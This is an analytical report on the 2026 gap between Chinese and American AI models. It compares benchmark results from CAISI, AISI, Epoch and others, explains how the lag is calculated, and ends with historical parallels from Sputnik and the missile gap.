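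CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were held-out tests, whose questions DeepSeek couldn't have trained for. PortBench, which CAISI built itself, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. The other held-out test was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a series of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI's results for V4 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, were as follows:

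| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 46% | 79% |
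| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% |
| **Combined score** | | **800 ± 28** | **1260 ± 28** |

GPT-5.5's combined score is 460 points higher than V4's. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, so 460 points multiplies them by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time (14 to 1). If V4 solves a task only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. The gap makes little difference on tasks that V4 almost always solves. The margins of error are modest. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 93% could be anywhere from about 92% to 95%.

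This is a prediction for a typical task, but the table shows that the gap varies widely by subject. V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but was far behind on the cyber benchmark, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI weighted each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. If those weights apply to the nine tests in the table, the three on which V4 did badly carried half the total weight. CAISI used only one benchmark each for cyber and abstract reasoning, and it had to estimate V4's cyber score from a sample of the tasks.

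But the mathematics tests could hardly have shown a gap, because every leading model answers nearly every question correctly. Giving these tests more weight would have made the models look equal even if they were not.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, which implied a lag of only about two months.

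The difference may exist because DeepSeek tuned V4 for well-known public tests or because it reported the tests on which V4 did best. To rule out a third explanation, that it had run the model badly, CAISI downloaded V4's weights to its own servers, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. It also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't pick them by their results.

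Some critics doubted CAISI's evaluation. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that a US government agency probably has its own political agenda, and that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap while CAISI's chart showed a widening one. In a Hacker News discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter objected that American models do best on tests that only the American government can run. The commenter added that a tester who overlooks bugs more often for some models than for others can unintentionally bias the result.

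The objection is strongest against PortBench, which outsiders can't inspect. It is weaker against CTF-Archive, which is public, and ARC-AGI-2, which a private foundation wrote. V4 trailed by 34 percentage points on PortBench and by 33 on ARC-AGI-2, which is also a private test, so it is hard to believe that CAISI rigged PortBench. The advance commitment is a weaker defence because it rules out picking tests after seeing V4's scores, but CAISI may already have known which kinds of test Chinese models tended to do badly on.

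CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. CAISI had found a lag of eight months for V4, so the new result is slight evidence that the agency isn't trying to exaggerate the American lead. However, some of the decrease may have come from a change of tests. The results for GLM-5.2 don't include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, and CAISI had added a new cyber benchmark. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4.

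Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a second estimate, for cyber alone, from its own tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6's. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, AISI found the same match on 70 narrow cyber tests and put the lag at 4.3 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range of four to seven months for recent open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Clark notes that the gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack.

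CAISI adopted this format only recently. When it evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025, it published a percentage for each benchmark but no combined score or lag.

### From scores to months

The simplest way to turn a score into a backward-looking lag is to find an American model with about the same score and count the months between the two releases. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and V4 on 24 April 2026, so this method gives a lag of eight and a half months.

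Capability jumps from one release to the next, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. It usually falls between two American models, and the measured lag is longer if the analyst compares it with the weaker one than with the stronger one. scaling01 reports both lags as a range.

The alternative is to draw a smooth line through the frontier models of each country. CAISI does this with least-squares regression, which finds the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. CAISI counts a model as frontier if it scored higher than every earlier model from the same country, and starts from the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to "reason" at length before answering. If the American line is θ = a + bt, where θ is the score and t is the date, the line reached a Chinese model's score θ_C at t = (θ_C − a)/b. The lag is the time from that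 date to the Chinese model's release.

Trend lines reduce the effect of chance in release dates and show whether the lag is growing. The lag is constant if the two countries' lines are parallel, and it shrinks if the Chinese line is steeper. But a straight line adjusts slowly when the pace of progress changes. A Chinese breakthrough would at first look like a point above the line, and analysts would have to wait for more models to find out whether it was a fluke.

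Calculating the forward-looking lag also requires a forecast of how fast Chinese models will improve. By CAISI's figures for V4, the American frontier rose from about 800 points to 1,260 in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. If Chinese models also gain 54 points a month, one of them will reach 1,260 eight and a half months after V4. If they gain 40 a month, it will take eleven and a half months, and if they gain 70, it will take six and a half. V4's backward-looking lag is the same in all three cases.

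The size of the gap also depends on the date from which an analyst counts. In a July 2026 post, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' ECI scores and projected that it would reach the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027. scaling01 described this as a lag of 11 months, counting from Mythos Preview's release in April 2026. From the date of the post, Chinese models would need a little under eight months to reach that score.

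Forecasts of this kind can be badly wrong. In mid-2026 the AI company Doubleword fitted a line to the shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) half-jokingly took its date from the day the line reached zero. In early December the best open-weight model was still about three months behind on the same index, by Raschka's count.

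The choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of method. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matched each open-weight model with the earliest closed model that had the same Artificial Analysis score. This put V4 level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 months behind, whereas CAISI put the same model eight months behind. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis and about five months behind on ECI. A statement such as "China is three months behind" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the test.

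### Epoch's series since 2023

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. Using data up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long it has been since the leading American model was no better than it. Scores within one ECI point count as equal. The largest gap, 14 months, comes from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

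Epoch's lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. CAISI measured V4's lag at release, when a Chinese model's lag is shortest. By Epoch's daily rule, that lag would have been four weeks longer four weeks later, unless another Chinese developer had released a stronger model in the meantime. An average over all days will therefore tend to be higher than an average over release days.

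Small revisions to the scores can change the measured lag by months. When Epoch published the series, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 146.8, so V3.2 hadn't caught up with o3. In the data Epoch published in May 2026, the scores were 146.5 and 147.3. The models hadn't changed, but V3.2 now counted as o3's equal under the one-point rule, which would shorten the lag for December 2025. Both gaps between the models are well within the margin of error.

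Epoch AI had not changed the text of its US-China series by November 2026. The closest thing to an update is its comparison of open-weight and closed models. Epoch says the gap between these closely resembles the gap between the countries, because nearly all leading Chinese models had open weights. It found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed models from January to May 2026, compared with three months in an earlier study that ran to October 2025. Epoch's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber alone at six to seven months in October 2026.

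Epoch's 2026 estimate of a four-month lag depends on a rule that favors the open model. Epoch recalculated the scores many times with resampled data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The two studies therefore don't show that the lag fell from seven months to four.

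A third way to calculate the lag is to divide the gap in ECI points by the rate at which the frontier is rising. The open models were on average 8 points behind, and Epoch AI has found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the lag about seven months. The same models, on the same index over the same five months, were therefore four, six or seven months behind, depending on how the lag is calculated.

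### Release dates, hidden models and training to the test

All these lags are measured using the models' public release dates, not their completion dates. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release. If American companies hold models back for safety testing and Chinese companies release theirs almost at once, the lag between finished models is longer than the lag between releases. scaling01 guesses that the difference in safety testing could add about a month to the lag.

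Unreleased models are a bigger problem because public indexes omit them. Epoch warns that its estimates may understate the gap for this reason. They probably do understate the US lead, since American companies have more computing power, but the size of the error is unknown.

Training to the test also makes followers look closer to the leader than they are, if they do more of it than the leader does. A developer can tune a model for a published benchmark, or the questions can end up in the training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?* provides the best evidence that this matters, using about 110 results from 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind the closed frontier on the nine public benchmarks, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Training to the test may not explain the whole difference, because the private tests may also measure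 different skills. Still, the pattern matches what CAISI found with V4. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on programming, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Testers can also make a Chinese model look worse than it is through poor elicitation, which means not giving the model the instructions, tools and time it needs to perform as well as it can. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai when it gave GLM-5.2 the mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. That is a large loss near the top of the scale, where a fall from 98.6% to 91.6%, for example, cuts the odds of success from about 70 to 1 to about 11 to 1. A tester who left out the prompt would therefore have rated the model much lower.

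CAISI also gives every model the same token budget on agent tasks. This is fair in one sense, but it lowers the score of a model that could solve more problems with more tokens. Estimates are rougher when time or access is limited. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had an unusually wide margin of error because its overall score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

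In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that the models wouldn't refuse the cyber tasks. That is sensible for comparing what each country's developers can build. But the practical gap for an ordinary user with a cyber task is smaller than CAISI's scores suggest, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards that users can't switch off, while anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without them.

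## Has a Chinese model overtaken the US frontier, and what result would show it?

No Chinese model had overtaken the best American models overall by early December 2026. Some had come first on individual leaderboards, and one had come second on a broad index, which was enough to prompt claims that the US had lost its lead. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, Axios wrote in *China just erased America's AI lead* that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". But according to the details in the article, K3 had only caught up with models that had defined the American frontier a few weeks earlier.

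### DeepSeek R1 in early 2025

DeepSeek R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and in February it was only 5 points behind the top American model on Arena, effectively a tie. In *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, the investor Tunguz (2026) counts R1 as the first open-weight model to tie for the lead there. Several others have done so since, but in Tunguz's view none has led by a meaningful amount.

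Arena voters liked R1's answers about as much as those of the best American model, but R1 did less well on tests. Raschka compared models on a version of the Artificial Analysis index designed for tracking progress over time, and found that R1 was 130 days behind at release. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, 130 days before R1, on 12 September 2024. By this measure, DeepSeek had quickly matched the first of a new generation of American models. No Chinese model has ever ranked first on Epoch's index.

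R1 was still a real advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that the gap between them was smallest around the time of R1's release.

### Kimi K3's results at launch

There was a stronger case that Kimi K3 had overtaken the US frontier. Moonshot released it through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4, and was the largest open-weight model at the time.

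K3's best result was in front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website or app that users see. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that within hours of its release, K3 was ahead of every American model on Arena's board for this skill. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives K3's rating as 1,678, against 1,634 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By Arena's formula, K3 should win about 56% of the votes between the two with that 44-point lead. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* reported that K3 led in six of the board's seven categories and came second in games.

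K3 ranked only ninth on Arena's general text board. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index with 57 points, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 59 or 60.

*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement, acknowledges that the model's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists a "noticeable gap in user experience" among its limitations. Fortune (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Moonshot had written this about one skill, optimising GPU kernels, which are the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip.

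The announcement includes results from 35 tests. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12, tied on one and lost on 22. Most of the wins were narrow, including five by less than one point. Two of the wins were on tests that Moonshot wrote. K3's largest loss was on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, where it scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3.

In July's announcement, K3 beat Fable 5 by 88.3 to 84.6 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. This was one of its bigger wins, but Moonshot AI almost eliminated the gap when it gave Fable 5's score as 88.0 in the model card published with the weights. That left K3 ahead by more than two points on only two tests, BrowseComp (web research) and SWE-Marathon (long programming jobs).

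K3's 42-to-35 win over Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon is hard to interpret because of Fable 5's safeguards. When Fable 5 refuses a request under Anthropic's usage policy, the request goes automatically to the older Opus 4.8. Moonshot disclosed that this happened on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks and might have lowered Fable 5's score. But Opus 4.8 scored 40 on the same test on its own, so the switch to a weaker model can't fully explain Fable 5's lower score. Changing models in the middle of a long job may itself hurt performance, or the test may be noisy. K3 also beat Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, which Moonshot added to the later table. The official leaderboard for that test marks 40% of Fable 5's tasks as downgraded.

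The choice of tests also helped K3. scaling01 noticed that 24 of the 35 tests covered either vision or work as an agent, and that none covered cyber skills, biology, chemistry or very long documents. The set also had no serious mathematics test. Epoch ran K3 on FrontierMath, its own set of hard mathematics problems, and K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

Opinion cooled after people had used K3 for a few days. A week after the release, Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* described the early technical verdict as "meh", partly because K3 used far more tokens than its American rivals.

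### The British and American cyber evaluation

The clearest evidence against parity came a week after the launch, from a joint evaluation by Britain's AISI and America's CAISI. One of the tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

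The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading American models reached that stage on an average of 20 tasks, and K3 didn't reach it on any. The American models' overall scores averaged 76%, against 32% for K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

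The sample is only 41 tasks, but the gap is too large to be chance. A model that succeeded 7% of the time would fail all 41 only about once in twenty tries, so K3's true success rate on tasks like these is probably below 7%, compared with about 49% for the American models. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond V8, the only software tested.

UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. The network also had no defenders, so K3's one complete attack doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run company.

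A simulated network attack can't show by itself whether a model lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that AISI had made this point about earlier open-weight models. K3 was also far behind on ExploitBench, where each task concerns a single flaw, so poor planning is unlikely to be the main problem.

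The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than at ordinary programming. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a developer that trained its model on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had focused on the programming and office work that customers pay for.

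Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's claim of a general US lead doesn't follow from the cyber results alone, because a country could be far ahead in hacking and behind in mathematics or programming. The government had broader evidence for such a claim in 2025, when CAISI compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, from software engineering to cybersecurity. GovConExec reported that the American models did better on almost every measure, though the comparison was a little unfair to R1, which was seven months older than GPT-5, one of the American models. Lutnick's claim was still true when K3 came out, but the evidence for it came from Artificial Analysis, Epoch's tests and Moonshot's own announcement.

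### How far behind was K3?

Independent estimates of K3's lag range from about one and a half months to about six:

| Source | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis progress index | 3.1 |
| scaling01 | ECI, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
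| scaling01 | ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |

The lowest estimate of the lag comes from the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 scored between two American models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, released 1.6 and 1.2 months before it. The trend-line estimate on the same index is about twice as long because K3 scored well above the trend for earlier Chinese models. If K3 was a lucky outlier, the longer estimate better reflects China's usual distance from the frontier.

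Raschka counts from the day a model's weights become public. Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights 11 days after the launch, so counting from the release of the weights instead of the launch accounts for only a small part of the 95 days. Most of the difference from scaling01's lower figure comes from the index, which uses a fixed scale to compare models over several years.

The largest disagreement is between Artificial Analysis and the ECI, and it comes mostly from K3's uneven abilities. K3 was strong in programming and agent tasks, which dominate the Artificial Analysis index. The preliminary ECI score gave more weight to mathematics, factual knowledge and chess puzzles. scaling01 had predicted an ECI of 158.3 from K3's Artificial Analysis score, but the tests gave 155.5. The frontier advances about 14 ECI points a year, so the 2.8-point shortfall adds more than two months to K3's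 lag.

The ECI figure is also uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2, which is almost four months at the same rate of progress, so the difference between a four-month lag and a six-month one means little. Fable 5 scored 160, just above the interval.

thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, and added that its unofficial ECI was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If so, the model that had supposedly erased the American lead was about as good as forecasters should have expected. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, put China six to eight months behind after K3's release.

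Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used METR's data on task lengths and found that open-weight models in general were 4.4 months behind closed models in September. It also found that their time horizon was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models. METR's own recent estimates of the doubling time for the whole field range from three to four and a half months, so Mozilla may have underestimated how fast closed models were improving.

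### Incompatible readings in autumn 2026

By the autumn, respectable sources disagreed widely about the size of the gap. On 5 October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst wrote that top Chinese models were 3% behind their American rivals, down from about 9% in May. Seven weeks later, Artificial Analysis scored the best American model at 65 and the best Chinese one at 47.

The 3% figure came from a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The gap looks larger when measured by points missed, because DeepSeek's model missed 18.9, about 14% more than the 16.6 Anthropic's missed. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

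The best Chinese result of the year came on 23 October, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. That put it second to Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and no open-weight model had ever ranked so high. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3. Moonshot made it by giving K3 more post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a finished base model to carry out tasks. K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3 on *JFinBench* (2026), an independent test based on Japanese financial certification exams.

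Artificial Analysis then revised its index. K3.1 Pro hadn't changed, but it scored 46 or 47 on the new scale, and its gap with the leader grew from 3 points to 11 or 12. Fable 5.2 widened the gap further in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 also set a record of 174 on the ECI.

Raschka's estimate of three months refers to K3.1 Pro too. The model's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 had reached the same level, and by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. If Raschka had measured the lag on the day K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's service, it would have been 52 days.

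Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag covers only cyber skills and predates K3.1 Pro. When Barry published it on 16 October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from a different company, Z.ai. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on another specialised test, which asks models to reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

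A model can be half a year behind in cyber skills and still be dangerous. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six versions of the browser whose users hadn't received the fixes yet. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. In one respect, this problem was easier than the one K3 had failed in July, because a fix shows where the flaw is.

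The highest estimate was a forecast. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, argued that tighter controls on rented chips and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

These numbers cover three Chinese models, on different tests and at different dates. Their units can't be converted into one another, so a 3% gap on LiveBench and a six-month gap in cyber skills can both be correct. None of the sources found a Chinese model in first place.

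### Criteria for a real overtaking

Since a Chinese model will probably top some broad index sooner or later, it is useful to decide beforehand what would count as overtaking the United States. A demanding but workable standard would have six conditions:

1. The model comes first in most of a range of subjects that evaluators chose before they tested it, and isn't far behind in any subject that matters for national security.
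2. It is also ahead on held-out tests.
3. At least two independent evaluators find the lead separately, and the lead is larger than the margin of error.
4. The model beats the best models that American labs have finished but not released.
5. It is still ahead three months later.
6. Its developer can run it in volumes comparable to those of the leading American labs.

K3's launch shows why a comparison should cover many kinds of tasks. China would have seemed ahead on the basis of front-end coding alone, but far behind on the basis of ExploitBench.

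Evaluators aren't independent if they share data. Raschka's calculation uses scores from Artificial Analysis, so ranking first on both would count as one finding. A joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI would also count as one. CAISI and Epoch would be a better pair because they use different tests and could be wrong for different reasons. CAISI is part of the US government, which says it is winning, so its results would be especially convincing if they showed a Chinese model ahead.

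Comparing a Chinese model with unreleased American models is hardest, because it requires access to the American labs. Without that access, a test can show only that a Chinese model has overtaken the best released American models.

Three months is roughly one product cycle. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks later. A Chinese model that kept its lead for three months would have stayed ahead of at least one new American release.

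A model is more useful to a country that can run a million copies of it than to one that can run a thousand, and China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3, and CFR says almost all suitable chips come from American firms. R1 was much lighter to run. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, while R1 used 37 billion, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

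The table applies the conditions to R1, K3 and K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is newer than K3.1 Pro, but K3.1 Pro was still the top Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in late November.

| Condition | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | No. Level on Arena, about four months behind on tests | No. First in front-end coding, far behind in cyber skills | No. Second on one broad index, then well behind on the revised version |
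| Held-out tests | No lead shown | No. Behind on FrontierMath | No lead shown |
| Two independent evaluators | No. A near-tie on Arena only | No. First on one Arena board, third on Artificial Analysis | No. Second at best |
| Unreleased models | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested, but Anthropic had stronger models in reserve |
| Three months | No overall lead to sustain | No overall lead to sustain | No overall lead to sustain |
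| Scale | Partly. Fairly light to run, but China had fewer chips | No. Needs many chips, mostly American | No. Same size as K3 |

None of the three models fully meets any of the six conditions. But requiring all six is a strict standard, and a government that waited for them would delay its response by at least three months. Evaluators could check a model's breadth and its results on held-out tests within weeks of its release. If two evaluators found a Chinese model ahead on both, that would already be strong evidence that the public frontier had moved to China.

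If Anthropic hadn't released Opus 5.5, K3.1 Pro would have entered the Artificial Analysis index in first place in October, two points ahead of three American flagships. There would have been headlines about China taking the lead, based on a single index, and the same model was well behind in that index's next revision.

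## What did the United States do when it feared falling behind before AI?

Since the Second World War, Americans have several times feared that a rival was overtaking them in an important technology. The best-known scare followed the launch of Sputnik in 1957, and commentators on AI later took the phrase "Sputnik moment" from it. Three others are useful comparisons: the missile gap of 1957 to 1961, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of 1982, and Japan's Earth Simulator, the world's fastest computer in 2002. The US government spent money or passed laws in all four cases, although the rival was clearly ahead in only one and partly ahead in another.

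### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. The satellite, Sputnik, weighed 184 pounds. A month later the Soviets launched a second, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in science and would soon be able to hit their cities with nuclear missiles.

The Soviet Union was ahead in rockets. George Reedy, an aide to Senate Majority Leader Lyndon Johnson, recalled in NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998) that the Americans had to combine three rockets to lift a small payload that the Soviets could lift with one. But the United States had far more bombers and better scientific instruments. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, told the National Security Council (1957) six days after Sputnik's launch that the government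 had never made being first a major objective. The Pentagon had assigned the American satellite to an untested Navy project called Vanguard. According to the National Archives' *Eisenhower Sputnik Conference Memo*, the Pentagon didn't allow the Army's more advanced rocket team to launch one, although the team's leader, Wernher von Braun, had warned in 1954 that coming second would damage American prestige.

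The launch didn't surprise the government either. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, reminded the council that in November 1956 the intelligence agencies had expected the Soviets to be able to launch a satellite any time after November 1957. The Soviets were only a month early. President Eisenhower told everyone present to say that the United States had a good plan and would stick to it. He thought the country couldn't try to outdo the Soviets in every branch of science, and he had long worried that Moscow wanted to provoke the United States into ruinous military spending.

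Eisenhower couldn't hold to this for long. Johnson opened Senate hearings in November, and on 6 December the first Vanguard rocket to carry a satellite exploded two seconds after ignition. By then the Pentagon had told von Braun's team to go ahead, which launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958.

A week later, the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to work on space, missile defence and solid rocket fuel, according to DARPA's *ARPA Is Born*. ARPA started with $520 million, though the armed services already had some of this money. Willis Shapley, who worked on the defence budget in the White House, told NASA that such an agency would have been unthinkable without Sputnik, because it cut across the Army, Navy and Air Force.

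NASA took longer to set up. Eisenhower signed the law that created it on 29 July 1958, and it began work on 1 October, almost a year after Sputnik's launch. It absorbed an existing aeronautics agency with 8,000 employees, three large laboratories and a budget of about $100 million a year.

The pressure for a space agency came largely from Congress, partly for electoral reasons. Reedy, an aide to Johnson, said that a Democratic operative named Charles Brewton had persuaded him that space could "clobber the Republicans", lead to tremendous advances and make Johnson president. Reedy sent Johnson a long memorandum on 17 October. Another aide, Gerald Siegel, recalled that Johnson needed less persuasion and telephoned two senior senators on the night of the launch to arrange an inquiry.

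The education law that followed Sputnik is the clearest example of a new justification being used for an old cause. McClure (1983), a former chief clerk of the Senate committee in charge of education, described years of failed attempts to get federal money for school buildings and teachers' salaries. The Senate passed many bills, but they all failed in the House. The Chamber of Commerce opposed them as federal interference, and disputes over racial discrimination and Catholic schools defeated those that survived its opposition. Carl Elliott of Alabama had also repeatedly introduced education bills in the House, according to WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*.

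After Sputnik, McClure wrote to the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, that the launch was their opportunity. The staff asked scientific societies and language teachers what they needed, and had a list by mid-December. McClure also came up with the name National Defense Education Act. He thought it was a "God-awful title", but it was hard to vote against.

Even so, the bill nearly failed. TIME's *Dead Calm for Federal Aid* reported in the summer of 1958 that calls for better education had mostly died down in Congress and that both versions of the bill were stuck in committee. Its sponsors in the House let opponents replace the scholarships with loans, and the rest then passed easily. Eisenhower signed it on 2 September. TIME had put the cost of the House version at about $1 billion over seven years, and The Harvard Crimson's *NDEA Progress Report* (1963) put actual appropriations at $90 million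 a year. The law paid for science, mathematics and languages, but not for the buildings and salaries that the education lobby had wanted most. It also required academics who took the money to swear a loyalty oath. A Republican staff member had suggested the oath at the last minute, and McClure thought he was hoping to keep his job.

Much more money went into research. Annual spending on defence, nuclear and space research rose from under $5 billion in 1959 to over $13 billion in 1964. It would have reached about $6 billion if the trend of the late 1950s had continued. Much of the difference went to the Apollo programme, which President Kennedy proposed in May 1961, a few weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit.

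### The bomber and missile gaps

The fear of Soviet missiles followed a similar fear about bombers. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet Union led Western observers to think it had many more long-range bombers than it did. The US Air Force expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. In October 1957, Dulles told the National Security Council that American intelligence had seen fewer heavy bombers on Soviet airfields than it expected. By 1960, photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown that there was no bomber gap.

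By then Washington was arguing about a missile gap. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and Sputnik convinced most doubters that the test was genuine. An official estimate that December, quoted by the CIA (1975), described the Soviet missile programme as having "an extremely high priority" and possibly being a crash programme. A month earlier, the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts that Eisenhower had set up in the spring before Sputnik, had warned that American bomber bases were dangerously exposed to missile attack. It proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of this, but the report leaked. Kennedy, then a senator, was talking about the "missile gap" by August 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

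The declassified estimates of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers show how little anyone knew:

| Estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| All agencies jointly, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

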